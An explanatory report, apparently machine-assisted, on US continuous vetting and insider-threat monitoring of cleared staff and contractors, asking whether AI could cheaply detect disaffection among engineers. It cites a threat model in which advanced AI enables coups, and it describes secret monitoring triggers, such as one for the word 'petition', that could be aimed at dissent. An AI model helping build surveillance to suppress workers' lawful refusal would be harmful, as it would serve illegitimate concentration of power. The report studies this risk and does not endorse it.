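# Continuous vetting and insider-threat monitoring of cleared staff, and whether AI makes loyalty surveillance of engineers cheap

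## From reinvestigation every few years to constant checking

Continuous vetting is the automated checking of records about people who work for a government, for as long as they work there. In the United States it has replaced periodic reinvestigation, in which an investigator reviewed a cleared person's life every five or ten years. The government has also built insider-threat monitoring, which records what people do on official computer networks and searches the recordings for signs that someone may leak, steal or do damage. Both exist to protect secrets, but they also give an employer an unusually full view of its staff. A ruler or company head might want that view to learn which employees are close to refusing orders.

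### Clearances and the people who hold them

A security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information. The three levels, in rising order of the damage disclosure could do, are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the process. An agency opens a case, an investigator gathers facts about the person's past, and an adjudicator weighs them and decides whether the person is eligible. This decision is called adjudication, as is any later decision to keep, suspend or revoke eligibility. More than 100 departments and agencies take part. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, while most agencies adjudicate their own employees' cases.

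The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the clearance process, counted 4,243,937 people eligible for access to classified material on 1 October 2019 (*Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, 2020). About 2.95 million of them had access, and the other 1.3 million were eligible in case their jobs came to require it. Some 1.38 million were eligible at the Top Secret level. Contractors made up about a quarter of the total, just over a million people. Nearly half of them were eligible for Top Secret, a far higher share than among government employees and troops. These contractors include the cleared engineers at private firms that build weapons, satellites and software for the government.

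These totals change with policy. The cleared population fell from 5.1 million in 2013 to just over 4 million by the end of fiscal year 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2018), which tracks government secrecy. The totals are also less reliable than they look. GAO tested 305 statistics that ODNI held on seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 191 of them inaccurate or incomplete.

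A person who was a good risk when hired may not be one eight years later, so for decades the government repeated the investigation periodically. *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*, an article by Vergun for the Defense Department's news service, gives the intervals as ten years for people with a Secret clearance and five for those with Top Secret. Between investigations, a security office knew what the person chose to report, what colleagues passed on and whatever else happened to reach it.

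Heather Green, then a senior vetting official at DCSA, gave Vergun an example of what periodic reinvestigation could miss. On 31 July an automated check found a warrant for a clearance holder on charges including attempted murder, from an incident the day before. DCSA confirmed the record and passed it to the person's security manager and to law enforcement. The person was arrested and lost access. Green said that without the check, the agency might well not have found out until the next reinvestigation, five and a half years later. But she was promoting a new system, and the employer would probably have learned some other way that an employee was wanted for attempted murder. A growing debt or a drunk-driving charge in another state would be a less dramatic but better example of what can go unnoticed between reinvestigations.

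Delays widened the gap further, because a reinvestigation due in year five could wait a long time for an investigator. *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026), published by ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that unfinished investigations peaked at 725,000 in April 2018.

### From WikiLeaks to the end of reinvestigation

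The idea of checking people between investigations predates the leaks that made it urgent. President George W. Bush signed *Executive Order 13467* in June 2008. It defined "continuous evaluation" as reviewing the background of a person eligible for classified access at any time during the period of eligibility, using commercial and government databases. The order made everyone with such eligibility subject to these reviews, but left their frequency and the deadline to standards that the Director of National Intelligence would set.

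In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave the website WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents that she could open in her job. President Obama responded on 7 October 2011 by signing Executive Order 13587, which is reprinted in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*. The order aimed to keep classified information reaching authorised users around the world without delay, while making agencies guard it better against those same users.

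The order divided the work among several bodies:

- A steering committee, under the White House budget office and the national security staff, set goals and reported to the president every year. A small permanent office supported it.
- The Secretary of Defense and the director of the National Security Agency jointly wrote the technical standards for protecting classified networks.
- A new Insider Threat Task Force, under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, had one year to issue minimum standards that would bind the whole executive branch. Its staff came from the FBI and the government's counterintelligence office.
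- Every agency with a classified network had to name a responsible senior official, start an insider-threat programme and assess its own compliance.

The centre therefore wrote the rules, and each agency monitored its own staff. Network monitoring is still divided this way, which is one reason its quality varies.

The government issued the minimum standards in November 2012, about six weeks late. They required each agency to gather and analyse threat-related information centrally, monitor the use of classified networks, train staff to recognise and report warning signs, and protect privacy and civil liberties. Federal News Network's *Obama issues agencies new policies for combating insider threats* reported at the time that the government had not released the details. Agencies were slow to comply. When the task force drew up a more ambitious framework in 2017 and 2018, many agencies were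 "still working to achieve" the minimum, according to the task force's FAQ from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center.

Two events in 2013 added to the pressure for constant checking. In June Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large store of documents about the agency's surveillance. His case concerned what an authorised user can do on a network. In September Aaron Alexis, a contractor with a Secret clearance, killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard. The shooting drew attention to warning signs that might appear in a clearance holder's record and conduct years before his next reinvestigation.

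President Obama's *Executive Order 13764* (2017) introduced the term "continuous vetting". ClearanceJobs' *What's the Difference Between Continuous Evaluation and Continuous Vetting* (2020) notes that people often use it interchangeably with "continuous evaluation", but the order defines the two differently. Continuous vetting means reviewing a person's background at any time to see whether they still meet the requirements that apply to them. Continuous evaluation is a tool for that review. It combines automated record checks with "business rules" for deciding which results deserve attention, and it applies to people who are eligible for classified access or who hold a sensitive position, meaning a job in which someone could seriously damage national security with or without access to secrets.

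Continuous vetting also covers far more people. The order applies it to anyone who works or seeks to work for the executive branch as an employee, a member of the armed forces or a contractor, including clerks who never see classified material. The president and vice president are exempt. In nine years, the government had gone from being allowed to recheck people who handle secrets to being required to keep checking nearly everyone who works for it.

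The reform that put this into practice, Trusted Workforce 2.0, began in March 2018. It was partly a response to espionage, but according to GAO, officials also wanted to address long investigations, persistent backlogs, practices that differed between agencies, and worries about information security. GAO had added the clearance process to its list of high-risk government programmes that January. Reinvestigations took up the same investigators as checks on new hires, so using software to check existing staff could free investigators to work through the backlog.

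In April 2019 another order (Federal Register, 2019) moved the main responsibility for background investigations from the civilian personnel office to the Defense Department, where DCSA took it over. By autumn 2021 DCSA had enrolled every Defense Department clearance holder, about 3.6 million people, in an early version of continuous vetting that drew mainly on criminal and terrorism records.

The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs the reform, records that DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. DCSA will still finish those that agencies had already ordered. Agencies were already scheduling far fewer, down from 7,716 in the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 to 73 in the last quarter before the change. The council does not expect to have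 the whole federal workforce enrolled in the replacement, continuous vetting, until September 2028. It rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting were running late.

### Two branches with different views of a person

Two kinds of watching grew out of this history, and the 2012 policy already listed them separately.

Record checks cover a person's life outside the office. A central service runs them for many agencies at once, searching official and commercial records for things such as arrests and unpaid debts. The checks can find only what appears in those records, so they would not flag a cleared engineer who has come to despise the project she works on but pays her bills and stays out of trouble.

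User activity monitoring records what an identified person does on a work computer or network, which can include the messages she writes and the files she opens. Each agency arranges this for its own networks. Because the monitoring can capture a person's own words, it can reveal much more about her opinions than any court record can.

The branches of monitoring come together in an agency's insider-threat programme, whose staff may, under the minimum standards, combine network data with personnel files, travel records, financial disclosures and polygraph results. They are looking for an "insider threat", which National Counterintelligence and Security Center documents define as the danger that someone with authorised access will use it, knowingly or not, to harm the security of the United States. The definition covers espionage, terrorism and leaks, as well as "the loss or degradation of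 departmental resources or capabilities". On a natural reading, that last phrase means sabotage or serious carelessness. An official could try to apply it to a work stoppage, although someone who stops working is not using her access.

The 2017 order opens with the aim that everyone who works for the government be "loyal to the United States". An engineer who refuses an unlawful instruction may be loyal to the United States without being loyal to whoever is in charge. Here, "loyalty surveillance" means monitoring people to find out whether they support their superiors or would disobey them, whether or not they have broken any rule. None of the orders described above sets up such a programme, but that leaves open whether the equipment they produced could be used for one.

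### Could watching stop a refusal before it forms?

Engineers matter in particular because rulers cannot do everything themselves, an old observation on which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) build their argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They write that even dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, and that the chance these people might refuse has limited what a leader can attempt. Their main concern is that advanced AI could do these people's work and make their consent unnecessary.

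Monitoring would weaken the same check in another way. The engineers would still be needed, because nobody else can build or run the systems. A leader can easily dismiss one engineer who refuses, but not a large part of a team, so he has to fear collective refusal, such as a petition with a threat attached, a strike, a mass resignation or a deliberate slowdown. Before engineers can refuse together, they have to find out that others share their doubts, usually through conversation, often in writing. A leader who could read all of it might transfer, frighten or dismiss the first few before the rest joined them. In the past this took a great many watchers, who had to be paid and might come to sympathise with the people they watched. If software can read the messages well enough, the number of human watchers could fall to a handful.

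Versions of this argument have been in print for some years, mostly about police and citizens. Carnegie Endowment (2019) described AI systems that help authoritarian states' internal security forces search huge volumes of posts, emails and calls for individuals who might threaten the regime. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, accepts that AI can reduce the Chinese Communist Party's reliance on human police officers, but doubts that it can make a population predictable. He expects people to stay inventive, especially when officials' blunders cause economic or personal distress. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that automated control makes mistakes, and that a regime still has to choose whether to risk punishing too many innocent people or missing too many opponents.

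How far this carries over to a laboratory or a defence contractor is uncertain. Engineers are easier to watch than a city because they are few, their employer knows each of them by name, and much of what they write passes through systems the employer owns. But a mistake may hurt a company more than it hurts a state that arrests the wrong shopkeeper. A company that dismisses the wrong specialist may lose work that nobody else can do, and the colleagues who see it happen are the people whose cooperation it was trying to keep.

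The question is therefore whether a government or company that already monitors its staff for security could use AI to detect disaffection among its engineers early, accurately and cheaply enough to prevent a collective refusal. Even with cheap data collection, this would work only if disaffection showed in the data, software could tell it apart from ordinary grumbling, and the leader could act on the result without provoking that refusal.

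## Automated record checks and the people who review them

Disaffection has to leave a trace before software can find it. Continuous vetting collects these traces mostly from life outside the office. In a hypothetical case, an engineer with a Secret clearance works for a company that builds satellites for the Defense Department. During a weekend visit to a friend in another state, police arrest her for drunk driving.

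### Enrolment and the databases

When the engineer applied for her clearance, she filled in a long questionnaire about her addresses, relatives, travel, debts and past trouble with the law, and signed releases that let the government look up her records. DCSA then enrolled her in automated checks, which can run at any time while she remains eligible.

The engineer will have to fill in the questionnaire again, because DCSA (2026) announced in May that cleared contractors must update it every five years, whatever their level of clearance. *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Smith, 2026) gives the agency's reasons, which are that the updates provide more current information for the automated checks and save investigators time tracking people down. Part of the five-year cycle therefore remains after the end of reinvestigation, but the engineer now does the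 routine work instead of an investigator.

DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* lists seven subjects that can produce an alert: terrorism, criminal activity, financial activity, credit, foreign travel, public records and the person's eligibility. How many of these DCSA checks depends on which of three "maturity states" of the programme covers the person:

- **1.25** is the starter version, built mainly on criminal and terrorism records.
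- **1.5** adds more sources, including financial activity and foreign travel. The engineer is at this stage, along with the rest of the national security workforce.
- **2.0** is the full design. The government expects to move the national security workforce to it in fiscal year 2028, if DCSA finishes the software it needs.

GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) describes the full design, in which automated checks of public and government records continue, agencies add their own data, and certain dates or events trigger further investigation. Agency data would bring vetting closer to an engineer's working life, although a personnel file is still very different from a transcript of what she told her colleagues.

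DCSA could learn of her arrest through Rap Back, an FBI service (short for "Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back"). The FBI keeps the engineer's fingerprints on file. When police book her and send in a new set, the FBI's system matches the two sets and notifies DCSA. A fingerprint match is less likely than a name search to confuse her with someone else, and nobody has to wait for the next scheduled search of court records. But Rap Back works only if the police take her fingerprints and send them in.

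Contractors are joining Rap Back later than many government employees. After a pilot with a few companies, DCSA (2026) set out three phases of enrollment. The first began in April 2026 and covers people whose fingerprints DCSA has collected since May 2018. The second covers those whose prints the FBI has held since June 2010. The third covers those with no prints on file, whose employers may have to pay for fingerprinting. Companies must give cleared employees the FBI's notice about the service, but employees do not have to sign it.

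### From an alert to a decision

An alert means only that software has found something for a person to look at. DCSA (2022) divides what follows into assessment, investigation and determination.

During assessment, staff decide whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing. They must establish that the record belongs to the engineer and matters for her clearance. They also check whether the government already knows. Cleared people must report arrests and certain other events themselves, so if the engineer told her security officer on Monday morning, the alert adds little. DCSA counts alerts with new information separately from alerts about matters that the person or someone else had already reported.

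Most alerts turn out to be minor. Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them. The department classed 92 percent as low-risk, 6 percent as medium-risk and 2 percent as high-risk, which still leaves about 10,000 high-risk alerts for the quarter.

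The total of 500,000 calls for some caution. The Performance Accountability Council charts DCSA's alerts on a scale that stops at 180,000 a quarter, though DCSA covers far more people than Homeland Security employs. Homeland Security is probably counting every database match, while DCSA counts only those that remain after some filtering. Heather Green, the DCSA official, told Federal News Network that very few enrolled people ever receive an alert, which would also fit this explanation.

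If the arrest needs a closer look, an investigator might obtain the police report, ask the engineer for her account and find out whether she has been in trouble over alcohol before. An adjudicator then weighs the file against government-wide guidelines on matters such as alcohol, drugs, debt, foreign ties and allegiance to the United States. The engineer would often keep her clearance after a single drunk-driving charge that she reported promptly. DCSA says it may work with a person to resolve a problem, and it suspends or revokes clearances in some cases. For staff without clearances, agencies instead assess whether the person is suitable for government work, under rules that the personnel office revised in June 2026.

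According to the Performance Accountability Council, an automated service called eVetting adjudicates less complex files without a manual review, and 39 of a planned 68 agencies had adopted it by mid-2026. DiMolfetta reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026) that DCSA also expects AI to cut parts of vetting from months to hours. This kind of automation helps most with people who have little on their record, while a person still reviews any file that might end someone's career.

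If the adjudicator moves to revoke the engineer's eligibility, Executive Order 12968, signed by President Clinton in 1995, entitles her to a written explanation as detailed as national security allows. She can ask for the documents it is based on, hire a lawyer at her own expense, reply in writing and appear in person. If she loses, she can appeal. For contractors, an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals can hear the case. An agency head may withhold part of the procedure to protect national security, but ordinarily a superior who wanted to remove an engineer by having her clearance revoked would have to give reasons that someone else could examine.

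These protections apply to the final decision. Before then, an agency can suspend the engineer's access while it investigates, and an unresolved alert can keep her out of a new job.

### Who is enrolled so far

DCSA's vetting services cover more than 4 million people. About 948,000 of those enrolled in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of the total, work for contractors. The government has finished enrolling the national security workforce and is now adding the group it calls non-sensitive public trust. These employees and contractors could damage public confidence in the government by abusing their positions, but could not harm national security.

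The progress reports give these figures:

| | Jul–Sep 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vetted workforce enrolled | 72% | 74% | 74% | 78% |
| Non-sensitive public trust group enrolled | 27% | 34% | 35% | 54% |
| Reinvestigations scheduled | 1,364 | 337 | 100 | 73 |
| DCSA investigations pending | 162,000 | 109,000 | 101,000 | 121,000 |

Reinvestigations have almost disappeared, but continuous vetting, which replaces them, is growing more slowly. The Performance Accountability Council had planned to enroll the whole public trust group by September 2025 and now expects to enroll most of it by the end of 2026. Much of the recent delay involved Homeland Security, which has agreed to speed up. The council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* describes guidance for adding people in low-risk jobs during fiscal year 2027, and the latest schedule shows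 this starting in the final quarter of that year.

Enrolment figures also overstate how closely the government is watching. In 2025 the director of DCSA confirmed to GAO that the agency was not continuously vetting everyone it had enrolled in the public trust group. GAO added that the number of sources checked varied from person to person. Seventy percent of the enrolled public trust group then moved from stage 1.25 to 1.5 in a single quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* for January to March 2026.

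These delays help explain why the council rated itself "Poor" on managing risk. "Poor" is one step above "Unacceptable", the lowest of the five ratings, and means that a goal is falling significantly short of its performance targets or delivery dates.

### The computer system

Many of the delays stem from one computer system, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS). It is supposed to replace several older systems and support every stage of vetting, from the first questionnaire to alerts years later. The Defense Department has been delivering parts of it since 2016, including the online application and a repository where agencies will record their decisions.

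GAO has criticised the programme's planning for years. In December 2021 it recommended a better schedule. The department agreed and later promised one by the end of fiscal year 2024, but missed that date too. In August 2023 GAO also found the programme's cost estimate unreliable, partly because the paperwork left out assumptions that could have invalidated it. GAO recommended that Congress consider ordering a new estimate. By then agencies were planning around a system with no reliable final cost or completion date.

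By the summer of 2024, senators were losing patience with NBIS. At a hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2024), one speaker called the system's previous nine months a disaster and warned that clearance reform would fail without it. DCSA completed a new 36-month plan that September.

DCSA's next leadership was harsher still. Overbaugh, who became acting director in November 2025 after the department dismissed his predecessors, told a House committee that earlier testimony had been "too rosy" (Overbaugh, 2026, *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System*). He said the programme now had a cost estimate to work against and had replaced its reliance on one large contractor with smaller, competitive contracts. DCSA aims to complete the system in fiscal year 2028. Overbaugh had an interest in blaming the people he replaced, but Smith reports that GAO also warned earlier in 2026,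 after they had left, that NBIS still lacked a fully reliable schedule.

The reform has made extra work for agencies and companies. When GAO surveyed agencies in 2024, 42 of the 43 that had to adapt their own computer systems to the reform found it at least somewhat challenging. One agency spent months preparing for a new case adjudication system in NBIS before DCSA told it the system would be cancelled. A contractor complained of having to enter the same kind of information in two systems because the move from the old one was late.

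The unfinished system also limits what anyone can learn about a given person. Vetting records are still spread over several databases, which DCSA is trying to combine. Intelligence agencies do not always recognise each other's enrolments, so a contractor who works for several of them may have to submit her questionnaire again. Continuous vetting today does not let a leader see everything the government knows about an engineer on one screen, although NBIS would bring that closer.

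### Where alerts pile up

Computers can search millions of records overnight, but a person has to follow up on the results that matter. The number of alert investigations waiting at DCSA rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the April to June 2026 quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*.

Overbaugh testified that DCSA carried out 7,600 "reimbursable security investigations", which each look into one specific issue, in fiscal year 2025. The council's abbreviation for the alert cases suggests that they are the same kind of work. If so, the queue in June 2026 was more than three times the number of these investigations that DCSA carried out in fiscal year 2025.

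The sudden rise has several plausible causes. Enrolment of the public trust group rose from 35 to 54 percent in the same quarter, and many of those already enrolled had just moved to a stage that checks more sources. New records for people who had gone years without a check would reveal many old problems at once, so that part of the rise should pass. But agencies had also been using the last reinvestigations to resolve serious issues raised by alerts, and that work now has to be done elsewhere.

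The council's main report for the quarter puts DCSA's total pending investigations at about 121,000, while the supplement puts them at over 152,000. One quarter earlier, both gave about 101,000. Overbaugh's testimony offers a possible explanation, because he distinguished initial investigations from alerts and from the investigative work that alerts create. If the smaller total covers only initial investigations and the larger one adds the 27,000 alert cases, that would explain all but about 4,000 of the gap, and different counting dates could account for the rest. However, according to a footnote in the supplement, its inventory covers only initial cases, which contradicts this explanation. Neither report explains the difference.

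By either count, the queue is growing again after a long decline. DCSA had hoped to cut it to about 80,000 by the end of September 2026. The council attributes the increase to alerts and to a surge of requests from the military and other agencies, and warns that investigations may soon take longer. Alerts now take up some of the time investigators saved when routine reinvestigations ended.

On 2 September 2026 LaToya Coleman, who runs security at the contractor ManTech, told a government advisory committee that unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving to new positions or programmes. She asked DCSA to say how long cases should take and to involve the companies' own security officers in resolving them. Jamison reports that Tom Giancoli of DCSA replied that the agency was gathering more information on how it handles alerts and had trouble reaching some of the people concerned. GAO's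 survey had already estimated that 35 percent of contractors found it at least somewhat challenging to get information about investigations arising from alerts.

So a drunk-driving arrest could hold up the satellite engineer's next assignment for months before anyone decides whether it matters. Her employer may know little, because the government runs the checks and handles the alerts, and the company has to ask about them. A government could conceivably misuse this information against its own staff and contractors, but continuous vetting would be a poor way for the head of a private company to study his engineers.

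### Do alerts find trouble sooner?

The best numbers come from an Army pilot more than a decade ago, which used the Automated Continuous Evaluation System on 3,370 soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. A Defense Department research centre had developed the system over about 20 years. Herbig, Zimmerman and Chandler explain in *The Evolution of the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES) for Personnel Security* that its designers first meant it to search electronic records as part of periodic reinvestigations.

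ClearanceJobs' *OPM releases security clearance reform report* (2014) gives the results, which the White House budget office had reported to the president in its *Suitability and Security Processes Review* (2014). The checks found damaging information that 21.7 percent of the group, or about 730 people, had not reported. Three percent of the group, about 100 people, had problems serious enough for the Army to suspend or revoke their clearances.

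Finding 100 such people in a group that size is a substantial result, and it helped persuade the government to expand the pilots. It does not show how much sooner the Army found them than it would have without the search. A first sweep picks up problems that have accumulated since each person's last investigation, so the figures are a poor guide to how many arise each year. The published results include no comparison group, and some of the 100 might have come to light anyway through a commander, a court or the person's own report. About six in seven of those with unreported information kept their clearances, so most of what the search found was not disqualifying.

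DCSA's later figures are consistent with this. In part of fiscal year 2021, it received 19,000 alerts on 14,000 cleared contractors, mostly about criminal conduct and money. Some 8,000 of these people had not reported the problem as they should have, according to ClearanceJobs Blog's *Security Clearance Process*. The blog gives this as 48 percent, but 8,000 is 57 percent of 14,000. By either figure, thousands of people had failed to report something that the old system might not have found for years.

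William Lietzau, then DCSA's director, preferred individual examples. According to Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*, he cited the attempted-murder warrant that his agency publicised in 2021 and a terrorism alert that January about someone who had been in the system for three days. These cases show that the checks can find something important quickly, but not how often they do, since an agency promoting a new programme will naturally pick its best stories.

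At least 31 of the 45 agencies GAO surveyed said that continuous vetting, Rap Back or a similar service had reduced risk, saved money or helped in some other way. About half said they had become better at managing risk when taking on new staff. Among contractors, an estimated 22 percent reported an improvement and 45 percent saw no change. These questions asked for opinions, and the ones about risk concerned new staff. The answers therefore don't show whether alerts identify problems among existing staff earlier than an investigator would have.

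The evidence indicates that when an arrest or a bad debt enters a database that DCSA searches, the agency can learn of it within days or months instead of years. It is much less clear that this prevents espionage or leaks. Record checks would find little on a careful spy with no debts or arrests. Biometric Update's *DHS's personnel vetting, clearance process still plagued by problems* reported that ten people with Top Secret clearances had been arrested or convicted of espionage since 2023, but could not establish whether continuous vetting had flagged any of them.

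### Opinions and conversations

Someone thinking of refusing an order would give the automated checks even less to detect. The satellite engineer could tell four colleagues that their project was wrong and agree with them to stop work without producing an alert.

Automated checks miss some facts that interest investigators. According to ClearanceJobs, they are good at finding criminal conduct and incidents involving alcohol or drugs, because a police record usually exists, but they will not flag relatives born abroad or overseas connections. Those come out when a person fills in the questionnaire. An arrest at a demonstration would probably be the clearest political signal in the data, but it would not identify demonstrators who left before the arrests began.

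Anyone who used records of debt and drinking to predict refusal would mostly find people with money trouble. Debt and drinking might sometimes accompany unhappiness at work, but illness, divorce or a bad investment can cause the same debts.

Public social media comes closer to showing what people think. Security Executive Agent Directive 5, issued in 2016, allows agencies to collect public posts when they vet someone, but they may not demand passwords or befriend the person online to see private posts. ClearanceJobs Blog's *security clearance reform* reports that most agencies have held back, partly because they lack the staff and expertise to collect and review the posts. AI could ease that shortage, since it can read large amounts of text cheaply.

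Political views occasionally come up in adjudication. The same blog found only two cases in a year at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals that turned on the guideline about allegiance to the United States. One concerned a contractor who had taken more than a passing interest in QAnon, a conspiracy theory hostile to the political establishment, and in an extremist militia movement. He got his clearance. Adjudicators assess allegiance to the country and do not treat every unusual opinion as disloyalty.

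Engineers planning to refuse together would have good reason not to post about it publicly. They would be more likely to talk over lunch or in a private chat, which the record checks don't cover.

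## Recording what staff do on government networks

If the satellite engineer discussed stopping work in a chat on a government network, the agency running the network might keep a copy. User activity monitoring can record what she types, who she is writing to and what is on her screen.

### What agencies must be able to record

The technical rules are in Directive 504 of the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security standards for classified and military computer systems. The directive is For Official Use Only, according to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *NITTF Policy & Legal*, so outsiders must rely on official summaries.

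*How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, a bulletin from the National Insider Threat Task Force, gives the definition of user activity monitoring in the directive's 2014 edition. An agency must be able to watch and log what a particular person does, at any time, on any device they use to reach US government information, to detect insider threats and support authorised investigations. The Committee on National Security Systems repeated this definition in a 2022 glossary, according to *user activity monitoring*, an online entry from NIST, the government's standards agency.

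The directive calls for five capabilities:

- **Keystroke monitoring** records each key a person presses, which can include words she deletes before sending a message.
- **Full application content** means the text of emails and chats, as well as data moving in and out of a program.
- **Screen capture** takes images of what she sees.
- **File shadowing** follows a document even after someone renames or moves it.
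- **Attribution** ties all of this data to a specific user.

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) lists the same first four items, but replaces attribution with the ability to set triggers, which are rules that produce an alert when a user does something unusual. An agency needs both, since an alert is of little use unless the agency can trace it to a person.

Most large organisations keep audit logs of who logged on, which files they opened and what they printed. An audit log might show that an engineer sent a colleague a message at 11:40, while user activity monitoring can also keep the message itself.

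### From the keyboard to an investigator

Monitoring starts with an agent, a program on the workstation that collects data and sends it to a central server. Most agencies use one commercial product for this, but some combine several tools.

The agent can record some users more closely than others. DTEX, which sells monitoring software, describes a two-stage approach in *Proactive Insider Risk Management for the Public Sector* (2024). The software continuously logs every user's sessions, programs, files and windows. Once someone has "elevated" a user for closer observation, it also records keystrokes, screen images and the content of applications. An agency can tie this fuller recording to a device, an application or a rule, or aim it at people it has flagged as "persons of interest". This is a sales document, so it is better evidence of what agencies can buy than of how they use it. But aiming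 the recording at flagged people is in tension with the task force's advice that agencies should reassure staff that insider-threat programmes "do not target individuals".

Each programme writes its own triggers, and the task force recommends that the agency's lawyers review them. It also advises programmes to classify the monitoring plan and share the full details with only a few people. The IT staff who install the software should not be among them, because they have unusually wide access and need to be monitored too.

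Keeping the triggers secret makes sense against spies, who could avoid any they knew about. But a trigger for the word "petition" would work much like one for copying a thousand files, and few people could notice it. Some programmes have supervisors or outsiders check their analysts' work, so an official who wanted such a trigger might need several people to cooperate or stay quiet.

The recordings then go to a "hub", the office where an agency brings together information about possible insider threats. The minimum standards reprinted by the National Counterintelligence and Security Center also give hub staff access to personnel and travel files, badge records, security violations and reports of foreign contacts. The personnel records that the task force considers useful include performance reviews, complaints about lateness, mental health records and equal opportunity complaints.

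These records often provide an innocent explanation for an alert. Someone who logs on at midnight may have moved to the night shift. But the task force also recommends using reviews, bonuses and planned job cuts to identify "unmet employee expectations", because a disappointed employee may be more likely to do harm. This is already close to looking for disaffection, although the aim is to prevent leaks and sabotage.

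An analyst at the hub checks whether the alert is accurate and whether it has an innocent explanation. If it still looks worrying, the hub or a separate investigative office opens a preliminary inquiry. Suspected espionage can go to the FBI under Section 811 of a 1990s intelligence law. Lesser matters go to the agency's security office, its personnel department or a counselling service.

Hubs vary greatly in size. Some have full-time analysts and software that ranks alerts, while others borrow staff from security, counterintelligence and personnel offices. Some bring in behavioural scientists to help interpret what people do. An agency can meet the minimum standard with a working group whose members bring paper files to a meeting.

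### An engineer's day

Suppose the satellite engineer spends Tuesday at a government site, using a workstation on the agency's classified network. With every capability switched on, the agency could collect the following:

| Time | What she does | What the agency can record |
|---|---|---|
| 7:55 | Enters the building and logs on | Badge record, user name, workstation |
| 8:10 | Reads her email | Text of each message, attachments she opens |
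| 9:30 | Edits and renames a test report | Keystrokes, changes to the file, both file names |
| 11:40 | Tells a colleague by chat that the project is wrong | Both sides of the chat, screen images |
| 12:30 | Discusses it further over lunch | Only that her workstation is idle |
| 14:15 | Prints the report | File name, printer, time |
| 16:50 | Copies test data to a disc | Files copied, possibly an alert |
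| 17:20 | Logs off | Time |

Under DTEX's two-stage approach, the agency would normally keep much less. It would know that she used the chat program at 11:40, but not what she wrote. The disc is more likely than the complaint to trigger fuller recording, because copying data is a standard security concern.

The official guides give no figures for the volume of data, so this is a rough estimate based on plausible assumptions. If the engineer types for a total of two hours at 40 words a minute, she produces 4,800 words, or about 29,000 keystrokes. If she receives fifty emails of 150 words and a hundred chat messages of 12 words, they would add 8,700 words. Programs that open and save files in the background might generate several thousand log entries. Capturing her screen every ten seconds for seven hours would produce 2,520 images. At 200 kilobytes each, they would take up about 500 megabytes,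 thousands of times as much as the text.

An agency could therefore store the text for years, and may have to. In its account of the directive's requirements, DTEX refers to a five-year minimum for keeping data. A message that nobody cared about when the engineer wrote it could still be available to a new leader four years later.

Reading the messages is much harder than storing them. A thousand engineers who each typed 4,800 words a day would produce 4.8 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute for seven hours gets through 105,000, so the agency would need about 46 full-time readers. Most of what they read would be technical reports and arrangements for meetings. Human analysts therefore depend on triggers to choose what they look at. AI that could read all the text would remove much of the limit set by human reading time.

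### The Defense Department's central analysis centre

The Defense Department has many hubs, and someone who raises concern at one hub may move to a part of the department served by another. After the Navy Yard shooting, the department created the DoD Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center (DITMAC), now part of DCSA, to connect the hubs. They send DITMAC reports of incidents, and it checks each report, adds any further analysis and alerts other parts of the department that have ties to the person.

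A hub must report any incident that meets at least one of 13 thresholds. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD Component Insider Threat Reporting* (2022) gives examples, including violence, terrorism, leaks and questionable allegiance to the United States. One threshold covers behaviour that casts doubt on a person's judgment, reliability or trustworthiness, including behaviour found through user activity monitoring. A hostile superior could stretch that wording to cover an outspoken engineer.

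One case in the audit involved both conduct and opinion. An employee of the Defense Logistics Agency had changed sharply in personality and performance, shown anger towards colleagues and sent senior managers a letter idealising Edward Snowden. The auditors decided that the agency should have reported the case, citing the thresholds for personal conduct and worrying behaviour, not the one for allegiance. The managers did not need software to learn of the employee's views because the letter stated them.

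The auditors examined 215 incidents from five hubs and found that the rules required the hubs to report 200 of them. The hubs had failed to report 85 of these, including cases of rape, kidnapping and threats with weapons. The Marine Corps had not reported 23 of its 30. Of the 102 reports whose timing the auditors could establish, 24 reached DITMAC within 30 days and 26 took more than a year. The auditors did not choose the incidents at random, so these proportions may not hold for all cases. The auditors blamed the senior official in charge of the programme, who had set no deadlines and had no system for checking that hubs complied.

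Many of these cases involved crimes or open threats, which are much easier to recognise than growing doubts about a project. If hubs were slow to report an arrest for assault, they would probably be no quicker to report a change of mood.

### Networks and conversations outside the system

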